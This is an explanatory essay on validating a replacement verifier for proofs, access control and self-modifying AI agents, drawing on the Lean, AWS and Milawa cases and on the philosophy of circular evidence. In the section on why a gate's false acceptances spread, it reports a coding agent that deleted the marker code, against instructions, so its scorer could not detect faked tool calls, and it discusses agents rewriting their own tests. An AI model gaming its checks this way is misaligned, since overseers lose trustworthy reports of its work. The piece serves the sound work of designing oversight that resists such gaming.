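# How to validate a new verifier without letting it validate itself

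## What a verifier does and what changes when it is replaced

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects submissions, such as proofs, requests for data or changes to a program. People and machines act on its verdicts without repeating the checks. For example, a mathematician cites a theorem once a proof checker has accepted its proof, and a server hands over a file once the access rules allow it. Someone may propose replacing a verifier because it is slow, too strict or too lax. Once adopted, the replacement determines what is accepted, so the case for adopting it has to rest on something other than its own verdicts.

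Mathematicians, for example, can write proofs in full formal detail in a programming language called Lean. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic.

Amazon Web Services uses an authorization engine for access control. When a program asks for a customer's data, the engine compares the request with the policies the customer wrote. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al.) reports that the engine answers more than a billion requests per second and allows a request only if at least one policy allows it and no policy denies it.

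Another kind of verifier is a gate on a self-modifying AI agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can rewrite its own instructions and code. The gate decides which of these edits to keep. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a gate that limits each edit to 12 files. It scores the edited agent on two sets of tasks, one of them held out, and accepts the edit only if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. An edit that gains more than 0.3 waits for human review.

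A kernel's verdict is more reliable than a gate's because a kernel checks whether a proof follows the rules, while a gate only estimates how good an agent is from its score on some tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, therefore reserves "verifier" for procedures with guarantees and calls learned ones "judges". A wider definition that includes both is more useful here, because the question of replacement arises with or without a guarantee.

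### Specifications and errors

A specification states what a verifier should accept, and every verdict is judged against it. Lean's specification is the rules of the logic, and the authorization engine's includes the rule about allowing and denying. Nobody has written down the full specification for Ganesan's gate. The aim is a better research agent, and the gate uses thresholds to test for one.

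A false acceptance occurs when a verifier accepts something that the specification says it should reject. A false rejection is the opposite mistake. A verifier that makes no false acceptances is sound, and one that makes no false rejections is complete. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness comes first in proof checkers because one false acceptance can undermine every other result. Release notes from Lean (2026), dated 28 July, describe a kernel bug through which a malicious program could get a proof of "False" accepted, and every other statement follows from "False".

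The specification can itself be wrong, and a verifier that enforces a wrong specification without error could still do harm. Chakarov and colleagues say that making sure the specification is the intended one is an often-overlooked challenge. In one run of Ganesan's system, an agent wrote the scoring program for its own research problem, the score pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks caught the mistake.

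The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict to be reliable, and it is nearly always larger than the verifier's core. Lean's documentation for comparator, a tool that checks proofs from untrusted sources, lists its conditions: the kernel must be correct, the program that confines the untrusted code must work, and the user must not run the tool with special privileges. The trusted base also includes the display. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with blue check marks beside them, as though Lean had verified the theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel. Replacing a verifier usually changes the trusted base too, since the new one may bring its own libraries, compiler and maintainers.

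### Why a gate's false acceptances spread

An ordinary bug doesn't spread much. If a bad change garbles the dates on an invoice, the dates stay garbled until someone repairs them, but the gate checks the next change as well as it checked the last. Other changes affect how the gate itself works, by deleting a test, relaxing a threshold or altering a library that the gate calls. Once the gate has accepted such a change, it accepts a different set of changes from then on, and some of those may weaken it further.

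*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. Its system lets coding agents rewrite their own code, scores each new version, and favours high scorers when it picks the parents of later versions. In one experiment, the goal was to stop the underlying language model from faking tool use by writing out a command and its supposed output without running anything. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted this as a faked tool call. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers, against instructions, so the scoring program could no longer detect faked calls. The agent received a perfect score of 2.0 without having solved the problem. The runner-up, which had made some real progress, scored 1.67.

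The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, but the agent could still edit a part of the trusted base that the detector relied on. Because the system favours high scorers, the sabotaged version was more likely to leave descendants than the unsabotaged one, other things being equal.

The usual defence is to prevent the agent from changing the verifier. Ganesan's system uses a protected kernel (unrelated to Lean's) to hold whatever would let the agent change its own grade. The agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can rewrite even the procedure by which they improve themselves, but in the main experiments the researchers kept the rules for selecting and evaluating agents fixed for stability and safety. Other designs lack this protection. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies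 agents that edit their own tests along with their behaviour, so the verifier can change as the agent does. According to Chen and colleagues, the main safety risks arise in systems of this sort when no human reviews the result.

A gate that an agent cannot edit can still change. Ganesan's operator fixed bugs in the protected kernel by hand during the project. Someone outside the loop has to judge each new version.

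### A hundred proposed changes

In this example, a team maintains a program in a repository that also holds the tests and settings of the verifier that judges every proposed change. *T* is the set of good changes, those that should be accepted under the specification. *O* is the set that the old verifier accepts, and *N* is the set that the proposed new verifier accepts. The old verifier is sound if every change in *O* is also in *T*, complete if every change in *T* is also in *O*, and perfect if the two sets are equal.

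Any change is either in or out of each set, which gives eight regions. Suppose that 100 proposed changes fall into them as follows.

| Good (in *T*)? | Old accepts (in *O*)? | New accepts (in *N*)? | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 45 | both correct |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | false rejection by the new verifier only |
| yes | no | yes | 8 | false rejection by the old verifier only |
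| yes | no | no | 5 | false rejection by both |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | false acceptance by both |
| no | yes | no | 4 | false acceptance by the old verifier only |
| no | no | yes | 1 | false acceptance by the new verifier only |
| no | no | no | 32 | both correct |

Six of the eight regions contain an error by at least one verifier. Two of those six contain shared errors, in which both verifiers make the same mistake. The new verifier makes fewer errors of both kinds, with 4 false acceptances compared with the old one's 7, and 7 false rejections compared with 13. But it also accepts one bad change that the old verifier would have rejected, and if that change disables the gate's tests, the better totals do little to make up for it.

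The risk from false acceptance grows with the number of bad proposals. Let *β* be the probability that the gate accepts a bad change, and let *q* be the share of bad changes that would weaken the gate if accepted. If the proposals are independent, the chance that the gate has accepted at least one change that weakens it after *n* bad proposals is 1 − (1 − *βq*)ⁿ. The old verifier accepts 7 of the 40 bad changes, so its *β* is 17.5%, while the new verifier's is 10%. If *q* is 2%, the chance after 200 bad proposals is about 50% with the old verifier and 33% with the new one. An agent that searches for whatever passes would reach these levels in fewer proposals.

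The sets *O* and *N* are well defined only if a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, and some verifiers use randomness. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) therefore requires that a verifier accept each input with a probability of either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. The accepted set then consists of the inputs accepted with probability at least 2/3. Taking the majority verdict of *k* independent runs leaves that set unchanged and cuts the chance of a verdict that disagrees with it to at most e to the power −*k*/18, which is below 1% at 83 runs. Repetition makes a verifier more consistent, but it also makes the verifier more consistently accept any bad changes in its accepted set.

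### Four kinds of improvement

"Better" can mean four things for a new verifier, and each calls for a different demonstration.

The new verifier may give the same verdicts faster. To establish this, one must show that *N* equals *O* on every possible input. *T* is irrelevant to this claim, and in the example the new verifier would repeat all 20 of the old one's errors. Amazon's replacement engine behaved the same as the old one and ran three times as fast. The code can change as long as the verdicts stay the same. Lu, for example, proves that moving a check from one component of a system to another leaves the accepted set unchanged. But a modification meant only to save time can also change verdicts. Carneiro (2024) recounts in *Lean4Lean* that Lean's developers extended the kernel with several features for performance and introduced soundness bugs in the process.

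Faster verdicts are also easy to confuse with faster proposals. In an experiment by Lu, a program-repair routine searched for programs that a fixed verifier would accept. Across 2,187 targets, the routine needed an average of about 10 calls when it used the verifier's counterexamples and 1,094 when it didn't. It could solve the same targets either way. A rise in the number of accepted changes can therefore come entirely from better proposals.

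A new verifier may instead make fewer false rejections by accepting changes that the old one refused. Validating it then requires showing that these additions belong to *T*. In the example, the new verifier accepts nine more changes, eight good and one bad. *OpenComputer* (2026), a project that builds test environments for agents that operate computers, includes a small real case. A verifier looked up image tags in the wrong place and so wrongly failed an agent on 4 of 10 criteria. After an automatic repair, which could alter the verifier and its documentation but not the task specification, all 10 passed. This shows that the false rejections went away, but it gives no information about false acceptances, since a verifier that passed everything would have produced the same result.

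Reducing false acceptances requires tightening the verifier. If the new verifier accepts nothing that the old one rejected, so that *N* lies inside *O*, it cannot introduce a false acceptance, whatever *T* is. Loosening it has no such guarantee. It remains to show that the newly rejected changes are bad. In the example, the new verifier rejects six changes that the old one accepted, and two of them were good.

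Most real replacements are looser than the old verifier in some places and stricter in others, and a single accuracy figure can hide this. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, kept an edit to that system only if agreement with official labels improved on a set of validation tasks. Four edits survived 32 rounds. That is a demanding filter, but agreement counts wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting as equal errors. In the example, agreement rises from 80 to 89 out of 100, which doesn't reveal that the new verifier accepts a bad change that the old one rejected.

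Finally, the specification may change, which changes *T* itself. Suppose the team now requires every change to keep an old file format readable, and three of the 45 changes in the table's top row do not. Those three become false acceptances by both verifiers, although neither verifier has changed. Chakarov and colleagues distinguish an optimization, which has to meet the existing specification, from a new feature, which needs a new specification compatible with the old one. When the specification changes, the team has to show that the new one is what people want and that the new verifier follows it. The old verifier's verdicts cannot settle either point, because the new verifier is meant to disagree with some of them.

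### The problem of the switch

Whoever approves the switch sees much less than the table contains. They can run both verifiers to find out whether a given change is in *O* or in *N*, but they have no such procedure for *T*. If they had one, they would use it as the verifier. They see 85 agreements and 15 disagreements. Eight of the agreements are shared errors, and one of the nine changes that only the new verifier accepts is bad, but nothing they see identifies these errors.

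Neither the old verifier nor the new one is known to be perfect. The old verifier's record in service does not make it a reliable standard for judging the new one. Six days before the kernel fix of 28 July, Lean (2026) had released a fix for a different soundness bug in the same kernel. A separately written verifier can have bugs too. The checker nanoda did not have the fault fixed on 28 July, but it had recently had a bug of its own.

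## Why a verifier's approval of itself is not evidence

A team can run a new verifier on the proposal to adopt it. If the verifier accepts that proposal, or passes tests that it generated itself, the result is almost no evidence in its favour. The argument for this has four steps.

1. An observation is evidence that a verifier is sound only if it is likelier when the verifier is sound than when it isn't.
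2. A sound verifier will probably approve itself.
3. An unsound verifier will probably approve itself too, and one that accepts everything certainly will.
4. Self-approval is therefore about equally likely in both cases and barely separates them.

Only the claim about unsound verifiers is open to dispute, because a verifier could have a fault that happens to make it reject its own code. But a verifier that is too lax is more likely to accept any code, including its own, and a developer who misreads the specification is likely to make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

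Suppose a team initially puts the probability that a new verifier is sound at 0.7, and a sound verifier would pass a given check 99% of the time. If *b* is the chance that an unsound verifier passes, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of soundness after a pass as 0.7 × 0.99 / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × *b*). The table compares a self-check with an outside test that unsound verifiers usually fail.

| Check | Sound verifier passes | Unsound verifier passes | Probability of soundness after a pass | After a failure |
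|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 99% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Outside test | 99% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

A sound verifier is equally likely to pass either check, so the checks differ only in *b*. If the only alternative to a sound verifier is one that accepts everything, *b* is 1 for the self-check, and passing it slightly lowers the probability that the verifier is sound, to 0.698. Repeating the self-check doesn't help, because a deterministic verifier gives the same verdict on the same input whether or not it is sound.

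Barnett (2013) describes a similar case in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, set on an imaginary island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor meets two islanders, A and B, each equally likely to be a knight or a fool. If A says that B is a knight, the probability that B is one rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If A says that he himself is a knight, the probability that he is one rises only to 2/3. A fool is wrong half the time on both questions, but when he is wrong about himself he always claims to be a knight, whereas when he is wrong about B he sometimes calls a knight a fool.

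Self-approval is worth even less if the source might be systematically wrong. Barnett considers a source that is equally likely to be always right, right half the time, or never right. If it answers yes when asked whether it is always right, the probabilities of "always" and "never" both rise from 1/3 to 2/5, since a source that is never right would also answer yes. Its expected accuracy stays at one half. A sabotaged verifier could behave the same way.

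### The fuel gauge

This is an old problem in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, analysed a subtler version, which he called the track-record argument. Someone lists many beliefs formed by looking at things, notes that nearly all of them were true, and concludes that sense perception is reliable. But checking whether those beliefs were true also required looking. Alston called the argument epistemically circular because nobody can accept its premises without already relying on perception, even though the conclusion isn't one of the premises.

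Jonathan Vogel introduced the best-known example in 2000. A driver named Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. In Barnett's version, the gauge reads "full" on the first day, so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she does the same. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

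Roxanne compared each reading with a belief that she had taken from the same reading, so a broken gauge would also have scored ten out of ten. If she had measured the fuel with a dipstick, a broken gauge would almost certainly have failed, and ten matches would have been excellent evidence. A gauge that picked at random from five possible readings would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million tries. A team makes Roxanne's mistake if it counts every change that a verifier accepted as a good change and then cites the verifier's perfect record.

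In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum traces the fault to a "no-lose investigation", one that could support a claim but that the investigator knows in advance cannot undermine it. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear such stories either way, so he learns nothing from them. Probability theory gives the same result. A claim's probability before an investigation equals the average of its possible probabilities afterward, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so if no outcome can lower the probability, none can raise it.

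One could ban this kind of reasoning by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. Stewart Cohen argues that the problem arises for every theory without such a requirement. But to meet the requirement, a person needs a second source to show that the first is reliable, and must first know that the second is reliable too. Since people have only a few sources, they soon return to one they have already used, or else they know nothing. Cohen later proposed that people can know, without relying on experience, that perception is reliable. Van Cleve (2015) examines this solution in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*

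Other philosophers accept some circular support. Van Cleve argued in 2003 that the only alternative is scepticism. Alston held that a track-record argument can give someone good reason to trust perception, provided that people can reasonably believe what they see without first showing that sight is reliable. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a blanket rejection of reasoning like Roxanne's goes too far and that modest restrictions are enough. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, instead finds the attempts to accept such knowledge inadequate. Some defenders say the only fault in a circular argument is that it cannot convince anyone who doubts its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge but simply doesn't know whether it is reliable, and she still seems to learn nothing.

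Even the most permissive of these views gives little support to a new verifier's approval of itself. Alston was defending sources such as perception and memory, which people cannot do without and perhaps cannot check independently. A team can do without a new verifier and can usually check some of the verifier's verdicts by other means. The reviewers of a new verifier are also in the position of Alston's doubter, because they have not yet decided to rely on it. Alston later conceded that a defender of crystal-ball gazing could use the same argument. If the crystal ball is reliable, its own record can show that it is, but this doesn't help anyone tell a reliable source from an unreliable one.

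### A limit on evidence that looks the same either way

A gate for a self-improving agent usually receives more than a single pass or fail result. It may also receive test logs, scores from many rounds and the agent's own explanations. Guo and colleagues state a limit that covers all this evidence together. Let *P*₊ be the probability distribution of everything the agent can see when a proposed change does no harm, and *P*₋ the distribution when the change makes the agent worse. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

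Suppose that the gate uses only this evidence. If it is deterministic, there is some set *A* of observations on which it accepts. Its probability of false rejection, *α*, is 1 − *P*₊(*A*), and its probability of false acceptance, *β*, is *P*₋(*A*). Adding them gives

*α* + *β* = 1 − (*P*₊(*A*) − *P*₋(*A*)) ≥ 1 − TV,

because the difference in brackets cannot exceed TV. A gate that uses randomness is a mixture of deterministic gates, so the inequality holds for it on average. At least one of the two error probabilities must therefore be (1 − TV)/2 or more.

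In the earlier example, a sound verifier passes the self-check 99% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time, so TV is 0.09 and the two error probabilities must add up to at least 0.91. Adopting the verifier whenever it passes gives exactly that total, with a 1% chance of rejecting a sound verifier and a 90% chance of adopting an unsound one. For the outside test, TV is 0.89 and the minimum total is 0.11. No other way of interpreting the same result can achieve a lower total, since the derivation holds for every set *A*. An agent that rewrites its tests until they pass also makes good and bad changes look more alike, which lowers TV. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, agents kept giving themselves high scores while many of their programs did badly in deployment.

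An agent's own evidence may still be useful under the bound. The bound gives no value for TV, which depends on the agent and the task and could be large if the agent's tests catch most harmful changes. The same inequality applies to outside evidence, so an outside audit helps only if harmless and harmful changes look different in it. Guo and colleagues add that the difference has to matter in deployment. They also say the bound doesn't show that their own remedy, a hidden audit, is the smallest or only one. The bound limits the sum of the errors and not each one, so a gate can still avoid all false acceptances by rejecting everything.

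### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

More evidence can lower the bound, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that even a gate that can read a proposed program's entire code has a limit. They treat an agent as a program and a gate as a procedure that compares the current agent with a candidate and always reaches a verdict. The gate's specification is to accept a candidate exactly when its true score is higher than the current agent's.

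The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It is no improvement, so the gate has made a false acceptance.
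- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate has made a false rejection.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that every gate has a program that examines itself in this way. Therefore, no gate that always halts can be both sound and complete for unrestricted programs. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. Their proof also builds the candidate that defeats the gate, and they extend the construction to an easier task.

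In that task, the gate only has to find one improvement in a list, if there is one, rather than judge every candidate. It may also read the code of the program that generates the list. The generator puts one specially built candidate first and fills the remaining places with copies of the current agent. If the gate picks the special candidate, that candidate outputs 0, so the choice is a mistake. Otherwise it outputs 1, and the gate has missed the only improvement on the list.

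Randomness doesn't remove the limit. If a randomized gate erred at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program could simulate all its possible coin flips and take the likelier verdict, producing the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code can stop a proposer from building the candidate that the gate misjudges, but that candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate from its past verdicts. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not the kind of procedure it describes, but this doesn't show that the person's judgment will be right.

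These are worst-case results. Useful gates can exist, agents can improve, and a gate can be sound or complete without being both. For example, a gate that accepts a change only with a valid proof of improvement is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that for this score it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem does imply that if an always-halting verifier for unrestricted programs certifies itself as both sound and complete, that certification is a false acceptance.

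### Time limits and a falling true score

Real gates have time limits, and Moser and colleagues show that limiting both running time and the number of candidates makes possible much of what the theorems rule out. Their gate considers a fixed number of candidates, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each for at most *T* steps. It returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current agent within *T* steps. It always halts, returns only candidates that improve the time-limited score, and finds an improvement if there is one within the budget. The self-referring candidate no longer works as a counterexample, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than *T* steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

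The guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every update raises that score while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit (measured score) | Solved after the limit | Failed | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
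| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and turns another slow solution into a failure. Only the gain changes the measured score, because a task solved too late already counted as a failure. All five acceptances are therefore correct by the measured score but false by the true score. The series involves no self-reference or attempt to deceive the gate. In general, with 2*k* tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*.

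A longer time limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. A team that does this should compare the latest version with a much older one, because each step loses only one task. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer evaluations.

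### What a failed self-check is worth

One objection is that a self-check can fail, and a failure is informative. In the first table, a failed self-check lowers the probability of soundness from 0.70 to 0.19, a far larger change than a pass produces. Barnett discusses a similar point by the philosopher Keith DeRose, who defended Descartes's use of reason to show that reason is reliable. DeRose argued that the attempt could have shown the opposite, so its success was not obviously worthless.

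The objection is correct about failures, but a pass is weak evidence. With the same figures, the self-check passes 96.3% of the time, and a pass raises the probability that the verifier is sound by 0.02. It fails the other 3.7% of the time, and a failure lowers that probability by about 0.51. A quick self-check is therefore worth running early to catch broken verifiers, as long as nobody counts a pass as a reason to adopt one. A failure isn't conclusive, since about one in five failures here comes from a sound verifier. The self-check also can't catch a verifier that accepts everything.

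### Where the demand for outside evidence stops

The old verifier also needed justification when it was new. If its approval of itself wasn't evidence, the evidence had to come from something else, which would have needed support in turn. Applied strictly, the demand for outside evidence would seem to rule out every verifier, including the one now in use.

Alston considered the general form of this regress. If a person must justify a belief by argument, and justify every premise of that argument in the same way, the process either never ends or comes back to something already assumed. Alston concluded that no belief could meet this standard, but not that all beliefs are unjustified. People can examine any one assumption while relying on others, but they cannot examine all of them at once. He compared this to tying something down with a rope. People can tie it as securely as they like, but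 they cannot also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on without end.

A team therefore has to choose where to stop, and one good choice is a trusted base small enough for people to inspect in full. In the last step, people read the code and check the conditions under which it runs, without relying on the verdicts of the program they are inspecting. Readers make mistakes, but other people can repeat the work. The inspection has to cover the whole trusted base, not just the verifier's core. Guo and colleagues keep the trusted part of their system small for a similar reason. Their audit uses a fixed scoring procedure rather than a second language model that would itself need validating.

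The other good stopping place is a long record of evidence from outside the verifier. Each pass on an outside test like the one in the first table multiplies the odds of soundness by 9.9, so one pass raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.96, two raise it to 0.996 and three to 0.9996. This assumes that an unsound verifier's chance of passing one test doesn't depend on whether it passed the others. If the tests all miss the same fault, further passes add little evidence.

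A verifier's record is useful when somebody has found out whether its verdicts were right. For example, an accepted change may have run in service for years under conditions that would have exposed a fault, or attackers may have tried and failed to get bad changes through. Acceptances that nobody followed up are like the readings on Roxanne's gauge. A record also applies mainly to the kinds of submission that produced it. Ten years of verdicts on changes by people who weren't trying to fool the verifier give limited assurance about how it will handle an agent that searches for whatever passes.

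A small base that people can inspect and a long record of use are both reasons to trust a verifier that don't depend on its approval of itself. Neither gives certainty, and Lean's kernel had soundness bugs despite years of use. The old verifier may have both a small base and a long record. A new one has no record at first, so unless people can inspect all of it, the case for adopting it has to draw on something they already have reason to trust.

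## Proving the new verifier safe with the old one

A team that relies on a proof checker can use it to check a proof about its replacement. The new checker's behaviour follows from its code, so the team can write a formula stating that the new checker never accepts anything it shouldn't, then try to prove that formula. If the old checker accepts the proof, the team has evidence for the claim from a checker it already trusted.

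Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for this purpose, requires such a proof before every replacement. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call the formula the fidelity claim. In words, it reads:

*For every x that the new checker accepts as a proof, there is some p that the old checker accepts as a proof, and p has the same conclusion as x.*

If *O* and *N* are the sets of formulas that have an acceptable proof under the old and new checkers, the claim is that *N* is a subset of *O*. The claim is about formulas, not individual proofs, so the new checker may accept a proof that the old one would reject for skipping steps, as long as a full proof of the same formula exists. This gives relative soundness, which means the new checker is sound if the old one is. Davis and Myreen point out that even a useless checker that rejected every proof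 would satisfy the claim.

### Why this is not self-approval

In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) compares having a prover verify itself to asking someone "Do you ever lie?", which is nearly Reid's objection. Despite the title, Davis avoided this problem by using the strongest version of the prover only to find proofs. A program then translated them into more detailed proofs, and a weaker checker that was already in use checked those. If the strong prover had made a mistake, the weaker checker should have rejected the result.

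An unsound checker accepts at least one false formula. If the old checker is sound, it has no proof of that formula, so the fidelity claim is false and the old checker won't accept a proof of the claim. So *b*, the chance in the earlier calculation that an unsound verifier passes a check, is zero here, provided that the old checker is sound.

That condition matters more for a fidelity proof than for an ordinary theorem. If the old checker has an obscure bug that lets someone prove "False", that person can also prove the fidelity of any new checker, including one that accepts everything. A single replacement could then do great damage, even if no ordinary proof had ever triggered the bug. A team should treat a fidelity proof from an untrusted source as a possible attack and check it on more than one system.

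### Milawa's first checker and the SWITCH command

Milawa is a simplified version of ACL2, an established prover for hardware and software. Its users define functions and prove theorems about them in a small logic, and most of the functions also run as Lisp programs. Myreen and Davis's *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover* reports that the original trusted core had 2,000 lines of code. A later version has 1,700, of which about 800 define the first checker, Level 1, and the rest process commands.

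Level 1 accepts only proofs written out in full from the basic rules of the logic. A proof is a tree of steps. Each step names a rule, states the formula it reaches and includes the subproofs it relies on. For example, one rule lets us conclude "A or B" from a proof of B. To check such a step, the program confirms that the conclusion has the form "A or B", that the subproof establishes B, and that A is a well-formed formula.

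Users can tell the kernel to verify a theorem, define a recursive function, or define a function that picks out an object with a given property. A fourth command, SWITCH, installs a new checker. The kernel carries it out only if the user has defined the new checker as a function with the same four inputs as Level 1 and the current checker has accepted a proof of the new checker's fidelity claim. From then on, the new checker checks every proof, including the one for the next switch.

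The fidelity claim describes a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a compiled program. Myreen and Davis quote the logician John Harrison, who called the jump from one to the other "a glaring leap of faith". Milawa makes the jump smaller by using the same definition for the function and the program. When a user defines a recursive function in the logic, the kernel passes that definition to the Lisp system and prevents anyone from changing it later.

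### The ladder from Level 1 to Level 11

Level 2 adds 26 rules that save steps. One of them swaps the two halves of an "or" statement. At Level 1, the same move takes two further steps after the starting formula:

1. A ∨ B, which the user has already proved.
2. ¬A ∨ A, which a basic rule allows for any A.
3. B ∨ A, by the cut rule, which combines A ∨ B with ¬A ∨ C to give B ∨ C. Here C is A.

For each new rule, Davis wrote a small program that generates the Level 1 steps, then proved that its output always has the right form, reaches the right conclusion and passes Level 1. So every Level 2 proof can be expanded into a Level 1 proof. Nobody has to carry out the expansion, because the fidelity claim is only that the longer proof exists.

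The project aimed for a checker that accepts a whole series of the prover's tactics as one step. Tactics are programs that simplify a goal or break it into cases. A Level 1 proof of that checker's fidelity would have been far too large for Davis's computers, so the project worked up to it in stages. The table shows what each level adds, the size of one sample proof at that level in millions of memory cells, and the time needed to check it. The sample proof concerns Milawa's method of calculating values, such as the factorial of 5.

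| Level | What it adds | Size of the sample proof | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Records of which terms are equal | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | The main method for splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
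| 7 | The complete case-splitting tactic | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Records of how a formula was simplified | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Simplification by rules without conditions | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Simplification by rules with conditions | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. Checking took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. Different proofs benefit from different levels, and Level 6, for example, helps little with a proof that is mostly simplification.

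Each level checks the fidelity proof for the next, starting with Level 1 checking Level 2's. The fidelity claim for every level is that anything it accepts has a Level 1 proof, not just a proof at the level below. If Level 1 is sound, then Level 2's claim is true. Level 3's claim, which Level 2 accepted, therefore has a Level 1 proof and is true as well. The same argument applies to each level up to Level 11, and Davis concludes that trusting Level 11 requires trusting only Level 1.

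The Level 2 proof alone contains 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB, although about 80% of it is general groundwork. The whole ladder has 13,563 theorems. Davis's original proof files totaled 8.4 GB. Myreen and Davis later combined them into a single file and abbreviated repeated parts, which reduced the size to 4 GB. Checking that file took 16 hours with Clozure Common Lisp, a widely used Lisp system.

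Davis had also checked the original files on several computers with different Lisp systems, in case one of them had a fault. The runs that finished took between 19 hours and 13 days. Some Lisp systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

### Twenty replacements in a row

Most verifiers don't come with a proof like this. Suppose a team tests each new verifier well enough to leave a 1% chance that it is unsound, given that the one before it was sound. Suppose also that no later replacement repairs the fault, which is plausible because an unsound verifier helps judge its successor. The chance that the current verifier is unsound after *n* replacements is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% after twenty replacements, 39% after fifty and 63% after a hundred. To keep the total at 1% over twenty replacements, the team would have to reduce the risk at each replacement to about 1 in 2,000.

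In Milawa, the logical risk doesn't grow with the number of replacements, because each new checker depends on only one assumption about the logic, that Level 1 is sound. If there is a 1% chance that Level 1 is unsound, there is a 99% chance that every later level is sound, whether there are ten or a hundred.

Some practical risks do add up. A hardware fault could let a bad fidelity proof through at any switch, and a compiler fault could make the installed program differ from the function in the proof. But the fidelity proofs are files that anyone can keep, so a team can start again from Level 1 on a different computer and recheck the whole chain, as Davis did. Rerunning old tests helps much less with a verifier that was only probably sound, because the tests will usually miss the same faults again.

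### Proving the first checker sound

Everything depends on Level 1, so people need a reason to trust it. Davis originally argued that they could read the core and compare it with the rules of the logic. They could not check the Lisp system running it this way, because Common Lisp systems typically have 15 to 50 MB of source code. A fault in that system could make a correct checker give wrong verdicts.

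Davis and Myreen wrote a smaller Lisp system called Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of machine code. They then used HOL4, a separate prover with a more powerful logic, to prove that the rules of Milawa's logic yield only true formulas, that the kernel's code follows those rules, and that Jitawa runs the code correctly. Together these results show that Milawa, when running on Jitawa, prints a formula as a theorem only if it is true, for any input and after any series of verifier switches.

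The theorem allows Milawa to stop with an error message at any point, for instance when it runs out of memory, so a program that always stopped immediately would satisfy it. Davis and Myreen therefore ran the entire ladder on Jitawa, which took five days, about eight times as long as on Clozure.

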